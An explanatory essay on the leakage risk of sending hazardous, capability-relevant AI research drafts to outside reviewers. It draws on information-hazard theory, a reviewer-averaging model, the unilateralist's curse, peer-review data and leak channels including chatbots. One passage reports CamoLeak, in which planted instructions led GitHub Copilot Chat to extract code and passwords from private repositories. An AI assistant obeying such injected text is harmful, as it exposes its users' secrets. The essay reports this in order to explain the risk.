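# Leakage risk from sending hazardous AI research drafts to outside reviewers

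## What a hazardous AI research draft is and why authors seek outside review

A hazardous AI research draft is an unpublished text that could speed up AI capabilities or enable serious harm if its content spread. The author may not have intended to build stronger systems, and may have noticed only late in the work that others could use the result to do so. Authors often ask people outside their group for advice before deciding whether to publish, rewrite or shelve the draft. Each reviewer then knows the idea and cannot be made to forget it, so authors have to weigh the value of the advice against the risk of sharing the idea.

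Suppose a safety researcher at a university trains small language models in a way that should make their inner workings easier to read. Along the way, she finds that feeding in the training data in a certain order lets the models reach their usual performance with a fifth less computing power. She can explain this trick in three sentences. She has tried it on three small models and can't afford to try it on a large one, so it may fail at scale. The big AI companies may have used it for years, or it may be new and work nearly everywhere. Her draft is nine pages long, and she is considering sending it to four colleagues elsewhere: two at other universities, one at a nonprofit and one at an AI company.

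A rough calculation shows why she hesitates. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reports that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, a saving of a fifth equals roughly two and a half months of ordinary progress (8 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 2.6), provided the saving survives at scale and adds to what the leading developers already do. If they already use the trick, the figure is zero, and she cannot tell whether they do.

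### Information hazards, capability-relevance and leaks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. If the researcher's trick does not work, it may waste people's time, but it is not an information hazard in this sense. The definition does not specify how large or likely the harm must be, and Bostrom expressly declined to weigh such harms against the benefits of knowledge. Calling a draft an information hazard therefore means only that it poses some risk, which is not by itself a reason to withhold it.

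Bostrom also classified dangerous information by the form it takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a well-prepared developer can work out, or sometimes just from the knowledge that something is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea that is already public. The three-sentence trick is an idea hazard, and the nine-page draft adds a data hazard because it includes code and settings. A covering note that says "please keep this quiet, it may be dangerous" also creates an attention hazard, because, as Bostrom observed, an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

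An idea is capability-relevant if it helps someone build more powerful or cheaper AI systems, whatever the author's purpose. This is close to what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call an algorithmic insight, a new technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. They include improvements to training, improvements made after training, and ways to run a finished model more cheaply, but exclude general knowledge that is already public. An idea's value also depends on who holds it. A training recipe is of little direct use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, but that person can still give or sell it to someone who has them. The researcher's university colleagues could do little with her trick themselves, but the people they talk to might be able to do a great deal with it.

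A leak is any spread of the draft or its idea beyond the people the author chose, whether deliberate or not. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their expert workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An outside reviewer is a person from another group or organisation whom the author asks to judge the draft before deciding whether to release it. Sending the draft to this reviewer is not a leak, since the author chose the recipient, but the reviewer may then leak the draft or its idea.

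### Why safety research produces such ideas

Research on making AI safe can also reveal ways to make it more capable. Understanding why a network behaves as it does helps researchers change it, and the change may improve performance as well as safety. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers then train the model towards the answers people prefer. Safety researchers worked on it as a way to make models do what their users intend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF as an example of a valuable secret, because a developer who had obtained its core techniques before publication could have made each generation of language models it trained markedly more usable.

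Testing for danger raises a similar difficulty. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a tester has to elicit that ability, so a better testing method can also be a better way to obtain the ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some work on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest among developers, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Methods of control can also aid misuse, since a model that follows instructions more exactly will do so for malicious users too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls it an open empirical question whether alignment work raises the risk of misuse in practice, and recommends that technical alignment papers routinely include a short assessment of that risk. The researcher with the training trick has to make her assessment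 earlier, before she knows whether there will be a paper.

### Whether the spread of capability ideas is harmful

People disagree about whether faster diffusion of capability ideas is bad at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives one of the main arguments that it is, using a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which safety research extends the range of systems that people can handle safely while capabilities research pushes the frontier outward. If the frontier moves twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. On the other side, the same paper says that faster AI research could speed up defences as well as attacks, and that rapid progress could push governments into reforms. Bostrom presents cases for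 both restraint and openness without choosing between them. He notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and cites Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that openness serves even a country's military strength better than secrecy, at least in peacetime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the question highly contested and take no side, adding that the answer may change as new abilities emerge. Authors who are confident that diffusion does good have little reason to fear a leak, but all others have some reason to fear one, even if they think it only somewhat likely that diffusion does harm.

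There is also disagreement about how much safety research adds to dangerous capabilities. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano was not persuaded that RLHF had hastened them by making AI systems more useful and profitable. He expects incidental progress from safety research to be a small part of total capabilities progress, and he argues that RLHF was increasingly something others would have done anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes and rejects this reasoning, arguing that advancing capabilities does much more harm than it appears to, even when others would soon do the same work. Christiano's expectation seems reasonable for safety research as a whole, but it is of little use for judging any one draft, since the average contribution can be small while a few drafts account for most of the total.

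### Why the author is a poor sole judge

The argument over RLHF continued in the comments under Christiano's post, and it shows how widely an involved researcher and an outsider can disagree about the same work. Christiano was the lead author of a founding paper on the method. His critic argued that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had the same effect as about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. But the critic was counting $200 billion to $500 billion a year as total AI investment, far more than Christiano had supposed, and on that basis Christiano was probably happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. They still disagreed about what that increase meant. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks,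 while the critic's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen weeks.

Nobody has established which of them was right, but the exchange separated a misunderstanding about definitions from a real difference of judgement, which neither man could easily have done alone. Christiano also volunteered an error in his own specialty. He had expected certain other safety methods to start working on fairly small language models, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. However, the discussion took place in public after the method was in wide use, too late to affect the decision to release it.

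Such errors have some ordinary causes. A researcher who has spent a year on an idea is attached to it and needs publications to get her next post. Bostrom remarks that anyone with a good idea will feel tempted to share it. He also thinks scholars are very likely to be biased towards believing that their own field deserves support, so he proposes that less prejudiced outsiders help decide which areas of knowledge to promote. He was writing about whole fields, but the point applies to a single paper too. Attachment can also make a researcher too cautious. She may be so impressed by her trick that she withholds something any engineer at a large company would find routine.

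That last mistake comes more from ignorance than from bias, so being honest with herself will not correct it. An idea's shelf life, or how long it stays valuable, depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon others find it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations confer an advantage for only weeks and others for years. To estimate her trick's shelf life, the researcher would have to know what other groups have tried, including groups that do not publish. One of her four colleagues may know. Each additional opinion can also make the decision more accurate, by an amount that depends on how independent the opinions are.

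### Four acts that authors confuse

Some ways of getting feedback expose the idea much more than others. Asking a reviewer a general question exposes the least. The researcher might ask her colleague at the AI company whether people there think the order of training data still matters for efficiency. The colleague learns the topic and may guess that she has found something. The researcher may learn from the answer whether the area is well studied, but not whether her particular trick is new.

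She could also send only part of the draft, such as the performance curves without the ordering rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar imagined case inside a company. A researcher needs to know something about another team's training recipe, so a member of that team writes her a cleaned-up summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data, leaving out the recipe itself. An intruder in the researcher's systems would then find only the summary. Sharing part of the work this way suits a long recipe better than a short trick. Once a reader knows that reordering the data saves a fifth of the computing power, there may be only a few orderings left to try, and a reviewer who has not seen the rule can hardly say whether it will hold in large models.

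Sending the whole draft to named reviewers allows the fullest judgement, but it also gives them the means to reproduce the result. The author still knows who has the text, at least on the day she sends it. If she publishes it, anyone can read it and she can no longer know who has it. An author may mistakenly treat an email to twenty friends as private because it is not a paper, but with that many readers and no agreed conditions, it may not stay private for long. Another may be too cautious to ask even a general question, as though that were the same as posting the draft online. An author can start with a question, then show part of the draft, and later send the whole, but she cannot take back what she has already shared.

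### What a reader can do with the draft, and the cost of asking nobody

The most obvious harm is that the idea spreads to people the author never considered. A reviewer might forward the file, describe the technique to a student, or mention it over dinner. There are many such routes, and most require no ill will.

Reuse is harder to detect. A reviewer may apply the trick in their own work, perhaps without quite realising it. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, an essay on keeping other people's dangerous ideas confidential, considers a policy that lets a person pass on a secret idea if they also reached it independently. The essay regards sharing under such a policy as mostly safe, but notes that knowing the secret may half-consciously steer someone's research until they derive the idea again and sincerely believe it is their own. The draft's author has no way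 to detect this kind of reuse, and the reviewer may not either.

The remaining harm could come from the colleague at the AI company, who may feel obliged, and may even have a duty, to tell a manager about a method that would cut the company's training costs by a fifth. A company able to use the method at scale would then have it, even though the reviewer told only one person and meant no harm.

Asking nobody avoids these risks, but the researcher may then misjudge the training trick. If she wrongly decides it is harmless and publishes it, every developer in the world gets it at once, which is worse than anything four readers were likely to cause. If she wrongly decides it is dangerous and withholds it, the part of the draft she set out to write, on models whose inner workings are easier to read, may go unpublished too, and somebody else may publish the trick within the year anyway.

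## What each additional reviewer adds to the decision

An author who decides alone relies on a single estimate of what releasing the draft would do, and it may be badly wrong. Averaging it with other people's estimates cancels out some of the errors. A simple statistical model shows how much each extra opinion helps, and how quickly that benefit shrinks when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the author.

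### Averaging several estimates

Suppose that releasing a draft has a true value to the world of −1, where a negative value means that release does more harm than good. Nobody can observe this value, so the author and k outside reviewers each estimate it. Each estimate has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a typical error is about as large as the harm itself. The errors in any two estimates have correlation ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The author averages all k + 1 estimates and releases the draft if the average is positive.

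The average centres on −1, so she goes wrong only when the errors together push it above zero. Its variance, which measures how widely it scatters, is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/(k + 1).

The term ρ is the error that all the judges share, which averaging does not remove. The rest is private error, which shrinks as the number of judges grows. The chance of a wrongful release is 1 − Φ(1/σ), where σ is the square root of the variance and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

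These figures assume ρ = 0.5, which is an illustrative guess. With no reviewer, the variance is 1 and the author has a 15.9 percent chance of wrongly releasing the draft. One reviewer cuts the variance to 0.75 and the chance to 12.4 percent. With two reviewers the chance is 11.0 percent, and with three it is 10.3 percent. The first reviewer removes 3.5 percentage points of risk, the second 1.4 and the third 0.7. The gain shrinks because adding one more reviewer to k existing ones lowers the variance by (1 − ρ)/((k + 1)(k + 2)). Even with unlimited reviewers, the risk would be 7.9 percent.

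The table gives the percent chance of wrongly releasing the harmful draft under several assumptions. In the last column, everyone involved also overrates the value of release by 0.5.

| Outside reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.5, shared bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 28.2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 11.0 | 14.1 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 13.9 | 26.4 |
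| No limit | 0 | 7.9 | 13.2 | 24.0 |

Without a bias, the same figures apply to the opposite mistake of withholding a draft worth +1, so a reviewer helps an overcautious author as much as a careless one.

### Reviewers from the author's own circle

The choice of reviewer matters more than the number of reviewers, because people who trained in the same laboratory, read the same papers and talk to one another every week tend to misjudge the same things. If that raises ρ to 0.8, three reviewers reduce the risk only to 13.9 percent, which is less help than a single reviewer at 0.5 provides. A reviewer whose errors were unrelated to the author's would reduce it to 7.9 percent, as much as an unlimited number of reviewers at 0.5. No two AI researchers are likely to be that independent, but one reviewer at ρ = 0.2 reduces the risk to 9.8 percent, which would take four reviewers at 0.5.

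A shared bias pushes every judgement in the same direction, whereas correlated errors can lead a close-knit group to overrate one draft and underrate the next. Members of the researcher's group may all lean towards release because they need publications or believe in open science. With a bias of 0.5, the author and three like-minded colleagues release the harmful draft 26.4 percent of the time, which is worse than an unbiased author deciding alone. If she has only one reviewer, replacing a colleague who shares the bias with an outsider who does not cuts the risk from 28.2 to 19.3 percent, even with ρ at 0.5. When the shared bias is larger than the harm, consulting like-minded colleagues increases the risk. At a bias of 1.5, it rises from 69 percent for the author alone to 74 percent with three such reviewers, because averaging removes the lucky errors that might have stopped her.

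Some evidence suggests that authors overrate their own work. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. The median author expected a 70 percent chance of acceptance, but only about a quarter of papers were accepted. This does not show whether authors overestimate or underestimate hazards.

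A friendly review can miss some risks, as a case from virology shows. Critics warned researchers who were giving influenza viruses new abilities that a virus might escape or that terrorists might copy the methods. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) says the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews, reviewers with closely aligned priorities and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. Armstrong thought these tools suited ordinary research problems but saw no reason to expect them to work for small chances of enormous harm.

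### The unilateralist's curse

Averaging helps only if everyone who knows the idea abides by the result. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes what happens when each person acts alone. In one hypothetical case, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

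Under the same bell curve, each holder of an idea worth −1 has a 15.9 percent chance of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. If N holders judge independently and any of them can release it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.159)^N, or about 50 percent for four holders and 58 percent for five. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or biased. The outcome depends on the most favourable estimate, which is likely to be further above the truth in a larger group. Bostrom and his co-authors named the effect after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

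If the holders' errors correlate at 0.5, the chance that at least one of five wrongly releases the draft falls from 58 to about 41 percent. If the five averaged their estimates and all accepted the result, the chance would be only 9.8 percent, compared with 15.9 percent for an author deciding alone. When the researcher sends her trick to four colleagues, she gives each of them the ability to release it. This could make a wrongful release less likely or much more likely, depending on what they do once they disagree with her. Most colleagues would probably respect a decision to withhold it, so the true risk is between 9.8 and 41 percent and depends on how often readers pass drafts on.

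Bostrom and colleagues proposed several remedies, mostly for people who already hold the same idea, such as pooling their evidence or abiding by a majority vote. With five independent voters, a majority would wrongly approve the harmful idea only 3.1 percent of the time. They also warn that sharing information may be impossible when disclosure is the act in dispute, as it is for an author with a hazardous draft. Giving every reviewer a veto doesn't solve the problem either, because it reverses the curse. If any of five independent reviewers could block release, they would suppress a beneficial draft worth +1 about 58 percent of the time.

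Another remedy needs no new reader. Holders who cannot talk to one another can each require a higher estimated value before acting. In an example where the true values of possible initiatives also follow a normal curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for each of two holders and 1 for each of four. If the researcher suspects that several other groups have found her trick, she can raise her threshold without telling anybody.

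If every author has to consult senior colleagues before publishing, the decision no longer rests with the laxest individual but with the laxest organisation. Suppose that five organisations hold the idea and judge it independently. If each leaves the decision to one person, the risk is 58 percent. If that person instead averages her view with those of three colleagues, at ρ = 0.5, the risk falls to about 42 percent. Most of the risk remains, and only agreement between the organisations would remove it. Yet an organisation that expects others to be laxer has a reason to withhold work from them, including work that would help with safety.

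*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that pressure to conform already holds back too much useful action. It lists people who acted against prevailing opinion to great benefit, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether their principle would have improved history. They reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past only by offsetting excessive deference to authority. The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where people widely understand the potential harm.

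In Armstrong's more practical test, the curse matters most for small chances of disaster, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies, and he thought that future AI combined all three. He says a chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because long trials will follow to catch the dangers. A training trick posted online goes through no such trials before others use it. One comment under the essay suggests a sensible procedure, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that each person reaches a view alone and the group then acts on the combined view. An author can do this by asking reviewers for their estimates before they hear hers or one another's.

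### Recognising a capability advance

The unbiased version of the model assumes that the judges' estimates centre on the truth, which requires that judges can recognise a capability-relevant idea. A dispute over Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), a language model architecture, shows how hard that can be even after publication.

The H3 paper, from December 2022, proposed replacing the transformer's attention mechanism with state space models so that a model could handle longer texts with less computation. Its reasoning drew partly on Anthropic's study of induction heads, the components that help a transformer continue patterns from earlier in a text. That study was interpretability research, which aims to understand a model's inner workings, as the researcher in the example was trying to do. A follow-up paper on an architecture called Hyena also credited interpretability research.

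An online post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presented this as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. The post predicted that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, but its author came away taking the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously. One commenter replied that other teams had credited interpretability for capability advances before, and that none of those claims had led to a real advance, least of all one that persisted as models grew. The commenter admitted that because so few improvements survive scaling, each case provides little evidence, while a single survivor could matter a great deal. Another commenter argued that capabilities work is easier and has more people, so even a finding that could serve safety equally well is more likely to end up serving capabilities. A third thought that interpretability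 was still far from dangerous and that barriers to sharing would do more damage than the occasional capability gain.

Nobody in the exchange disputed that the H3 team had learned from the Anthropic study. They disagreed about whether the result would ever matter much. An acknowledgement in a paper can't settle that, or show whether the team would have reached the same design without the study. A good record so far also may not last. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* guesses that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, but would stumble on some before it had done enough for safety. A reviewer who calls every interpretability draft harmless could therefore be right for years before misjudging one that contains such an insight.

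### How far reviewers agree

The best measurements of reviewer agreement come from NeurIPS. In 2014, programme chairs Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees made opposite decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9 percent. Each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

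Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0 percent, compared with the 35.1 percent expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. About half of the accepted papers would again have been different with a different committee. Some area chairs later compared the two sets of reviews for papers on which the committees had split. In nearly half of their answers, they described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found something the other had missed, such as a faulty proof or closely related earlier work.

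A discovery like that is worth more than the averaging model implies, because a fact can settle a question that any number of opinions would leave open. If the researcher's colleague at the AI company knows that developers have used her trick for years, that answer counts for more than the other three reviewers' guesses.

Both experiments also produced results that are closer to judging a paper's effects than acceptance decisions are. In 2014, reviewers marked whether each paper might have a major impact. The marks from the two committees correlated at only 0.27. For accepted papers, the impact marks correlated at 0.16 with citations seven years later, while the main quality score showed no significant correlation with citations. Reviewers were somewhat better at spotting weak papers, although one rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations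 are a crude measure of influence, since an idea can help a company's engineers without being cited.

The 2021 committees could also flag papers for ethics review, including for potentially harmful applications. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. Chance would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags were not purely random. But an author who relied on one committee would have missed most of the concerns the other raised. This is the conference result most relevant to hazardous drafts, although it rests on very few papers and also covers concerns such as privacy and discrimination.

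More recent work has found similar results. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, analysed 134,912 reviews from nine years of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Differences in paper quality explained between 38 and 58 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the year, and simulated pairs of committees disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers. The method probably understates disagreement, because reviewers see one another's comments before settling their final scores, and the analysis attributes the resulting convergence to paper quality. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses a simpler measure across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer preferred one of two papers, a different reviewer shared that preference 61.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

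None of these figures gives a value for ρ, because two reviewers may agree either because both are right or because both made the same mistake, and only a comparison with the truth can show which. The figures do suggest that the model's errors are about the right size. After correcting for how harsh each reviewer was, Cortes and Lawrence found that half of the variation in scores came from reviewers' individual opinions and the other half from what reviewers had in common. Their simulations also showed the same diminishing returns from extra reviewers.

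### How well experts predict results

A few studies have compared predictions with actual results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave 25 researchers in natural language processing descriptions of two competing ideas and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers with a relevant background judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes apiece. Their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss. Even the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, averaged 60.0 percent.

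Individual researchers matched their group's majority 75.1 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 69 percent expected from five coin tosses, so their answers had little in common beyond chance. The sample is small (48.9 percent is 22 correct answers out of 45), and an outside reviewer with a full draft and an afternoon to read it might do better. The task also differs from judging hazard. But an author who asks whether a trick will work in large models is asking for a similar forecast, and she should not treat five quick opinions as a reliable answer.

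Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and connected it to a paper search tool. It outperformed the researchers on the same 45 pairs, choosing correctly in 64.4 percent of them. It was also correct in 77 percent of a larger test set and in 63.6 percent of comparisons drawn from 35 unpublished projects. Using such a system would not add a human reader, but the draft would pass through an outside company's servers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1 percent accuracy on a similar task for a fine-tuned model with about 8 billion parameters, small enough for an author to run on her own machine and get a second opinion without exposing the idea to anyone. However, these models learned to pick the better of two ideas on a benchmark, so she could not use them to find out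 how much computing power the trick would save at scale, or whether a company already uses it in secret.

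## How an idea spreads from a reader, and how often

Suppose the researcher sends her nine-page draft to all four colleagues. By the end of the week, each has the file in their inbox and knows the three-sentence trick. The idea can leak through the file or through a reader's memory, so it could still spread even if she recovered every copy. Which leaks matter most depends on her readers' habits and on the idea itself.

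### Properties that make an idea hard to contain

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how hard an AI technique is to protect. The most obvious is size, since anyone can memorise three sentences in one reading, but a thief who wants a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code has to copy files. Access also matters because everyone who needs the idea for their work can leak it. Inside a company, that includes engineers and IT staff. For a draft, it means the reviewers and anyone they ask for help.

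The medium and location of an idea determine which methods of theft can work. The trick exists as a PDF, as code on the researcher's computer and in the memories of five people. Encrypting the PDF doesn't protect the code or what those people know. Observability, the remaining property, is how much an outsider can infer from the finished system. Once companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, competitors could see the concept and copy it. A change in the order of training data leaves no such sign, so a rival can't discover the trick by studying the researcher's models, and she can't tell from a company's next model whether its engineers used it.

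Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list two more properties, which affect how valuable an idea is to whoever obtains it rather than how secure it is. Transferability is how easily the idea carries over to other model families, hardware and tasks. An ordering rule that works for any language model will interest more people than one that depends on quirks of the researcher's code. Shelf life is how long the idea stays useful before something better replaces it, and a reader who lets it slip after that does little harm. The researcher can see that her idea is small and hard to observe, but she is consulting reviewers partly to find out how well it transfers and how long it will last.

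### Forwarded files and forgotten copies

The simplest leak is a forwarded email, often sent for a respectable reason. A busy professor may ask a doctoral student to read the draft first. McDowell, Knutsen and colleagues (2019), in *Co-reviewing and ghostwriting by early-career researchers in the peer review of manuscripts*, surveyed 498 people about this practice at scientific journals. They found that 73 percent had contributed to a review that a journal had asked someone else to write. Of the 374 who answered a further question, 171 (46 percent) knew that their supervisor had withheld their name from the journal. Thirty respondents said their supervisor had explained that the journal did not let junior researchers review, or required permission that the supervisor had not obtained.

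Most respondents were early-career life scientists, and the survey team recruited partly through its own contacts among biomedical postdocs, so these percentages do not describe scientists in general. But they show that many researchers regard passing a manuscript to a student as ordinary teaching. Ninety-five percent of respondents said that involving a research group in peer review is beneficial. A reader with that background may take "please keep this confidential" to mean "keep it within your group", and the author may never learn how many people that includes.

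Even a reader who forwards nothing creates copies. One attachment can end up on a mail server, in a laptop's download folder and in an automatic backup, so four readers can create twelve copies. Deleting the email removes only one of each reader's three. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that extra copies are often less well protected than the original and collect in places such as personal devices, chat logs, shared documents, abandoned code repositories and drafts of grant applications. *Possible breach of reviewer confidentiality*, a case published by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, mentions mislaid printouts, shared computers and lost memory sticks.

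An intruder may find one of these copies by accident. Someone who steals a professor's email password to send fraudulent invoices also gets every draft in the mailbox. Most such thieves would not recognise a valuable training trick, so this kind of theft is probably a smaller risk for the researcher's draft than for a text whose danger is obvious from its title. The risk is greater if the thief sells the whole mailbox to someone who will search it.

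### Conversation, hints and elicitation

A reader can also give away the trick without sending anything. At a conference, one of the university colleagues hears a talk about preparing training data and remarks that a friend has saved a fifth of her computing power by changing the order. He may even think he is doing her a favour by crediting her. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted saw accidental disclosure in casual conversation, at talks and at social events as a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address.

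A more careful colleague might reveal that a secret exists but keep the ordering rule to himself. This can still give away most of the idea's value. Imagine an engineer with a list of 64 possible changes to her training method, exactly one of which works. Testing them in random order, she needs 32.5 tests on average to find it. If she hears that the secret concerns the order of the data, and only four of the changes do, the average falls to 2.5. The hint saves her 30 tests, and the full rule would save only 1.5 more. The numbers are invented, and a real engineer may not have the right change on her list, but a hint is worth most to people already close to the idea.

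Silence can give the same hint. If the colleague usually talks freely about data ordering and one day declines to discuss it, an attentive listener may guess why. A reader who has agreed to keep an idea secret therefore has to go on behaving much as he did before, which is harder than not repeating the idea.

Some listeners deliberately seek information through elicitation, a technique from intelligence work in which someone steers an apparently innocent conversation so that the other person volunteers information. For example, the questioner might claim that data ordering stopped mattering years ago and wait for an expert to correct him. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially vulnerable to this because their culture rewards open technical discussion and they may not recognise which details are secret. Dinners and receptions make people even less cautious, and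 a questioner can also use online forums and group chats without meeting anyone.

The same report covers bribery, extortion and seduction, but few people would go to that much trouble for one university draft of uncertain value. Elicitation costs little more than a conference ticket. It also works on a reader who has never heard of the draft's author, as long as the questioner knows that the reader sees unpublished work in the field.

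### Reuse in the reader's own work

A reader may use the idea without saying where it came from, either by copying it outright or by half-consciously rediscovering it, as described earlier. Rediscovery is harder to judge. The draft can also influence a reader who never adopts the trick. If it reports that two other orderings made no difference, the colleague at the nonprofit might cancel an experiment on them and spend the money on something more promising. Experts at the RAND workshop discussed the value of knowing what does not work, and a reader can use that knowledge without reproducing any of the author's results.

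Not all scientists regard such reuse as misconduct. A commentary from the Online Ethics Center argues that reviewers may properly use some ideas they find in unpublished manuscripts, because scientists agree to review partly to learn and because science progresses collectively. Its writer admits there is a grey area. The argument has some force for ordinary papers, where reuse mainly harms the author by denying her credit, but it does not fit a hazardous draft, whose author is asking whether anyone should use the idea at all. A reader who has spent years reviewing for journals may still apply the ordinary standard to a hazardous draft unless its author tells him otherwise.

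### AI assistants as readers

A reviewer who wants a summary or a check of the mathematics may paste the draft into a chatbot. If the chatbot is a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, the provider receives a copy of the draft. The provider's policies, the type of account and the user's settings determine how long the provider keeps the copy, whether it trains future models on it and which employees can read it. Business accounts generally have stricter terms than free ones. A court can also override a promise of deletion. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

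The provider's staff are more likely to see a draft if it concerns dangerous abilities, because providers commonly let authorised employees examine conversations that an automatic filter has flagged for possible misuse. A paper on training order would probably not trigger such a filter, but one on eliciting cyberattack skills from a model might. The provider is also often one of the few organisations with enough computing power to exploit a capability-relevant idea, which makes a chat with its model an awkward place to leave one, even if the provider does not search customers' chats for research ideas.

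Training a model on the text is a slower and less certain way for the idea to spread. The model is unlikely to repeat three sentences that appeared once among trillions of words of training data, but the author cannot check, and she has no practical way to get them removed afterwards.

Other AI assistants read the draft without anyone deciding to show it to them. A tool that summarises email may process the attachment on arrival, and a tool that transcribes meetings will record the video call in which two reviewers discuss it. If the reviewer at the AI company saves the draft in a shared folder, a colleague's assistant may find it there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a related danger inside companies, where a coding assistant with access to all of an organisation's code can suggest a secret technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Outsiders can exploit such access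 too. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called CamoLeak, which planted instructions for GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant and extracted source code and passwords from private repositories.

Funders have tried to stop their reviewers from using hosted models in this way. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques. That December, the US National Science Foundation told its reviewers not to upload proposals to unapproved AI tools. Conference rules vary more. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, adopted two policies for 2026. One bans reviewers from using language models, and the other lets them give submissions to models whose providers do not train on the text and limit how long they keep it. None of these rules covers friends or colleagues who read a private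 draft, so the researcher has to ask them if she wants it kept out of chatbots.

If a reviewer consults a hosted model that can search the web, its queries may reveal hints about the draft to the search company as well as to the model's provider. A model running on her own computer keeps the draft private only if she disconnects it from outside tools and keeps its logs out of her cloud backup. Models that fit on one computer are usually weaker than the best hosted ones, though that may not matter much for spotting an error in a proof.

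### From a leaked idea to a working result

A leak does harm only if someone can act on it, and few people have the resources to use a new training recipe. Techniques for improving a finished model require far fewer resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that methods such as fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset) and better prompting could let a small team or even one person strengthen a publicly available model. Many more people could therefore do harm with a leaked technique of this sort than with a leaked training recipe.

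A company that receives a proven idea from a leak can save money by skipping many of the trials needed to develop it. The RAND team gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models reportedly rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, thanks partly to better algorithms. DeepSeek put the computing cost of one model's final training run at $5.6 million, but that figure left out its earlier research and trial experiments, and analysts estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

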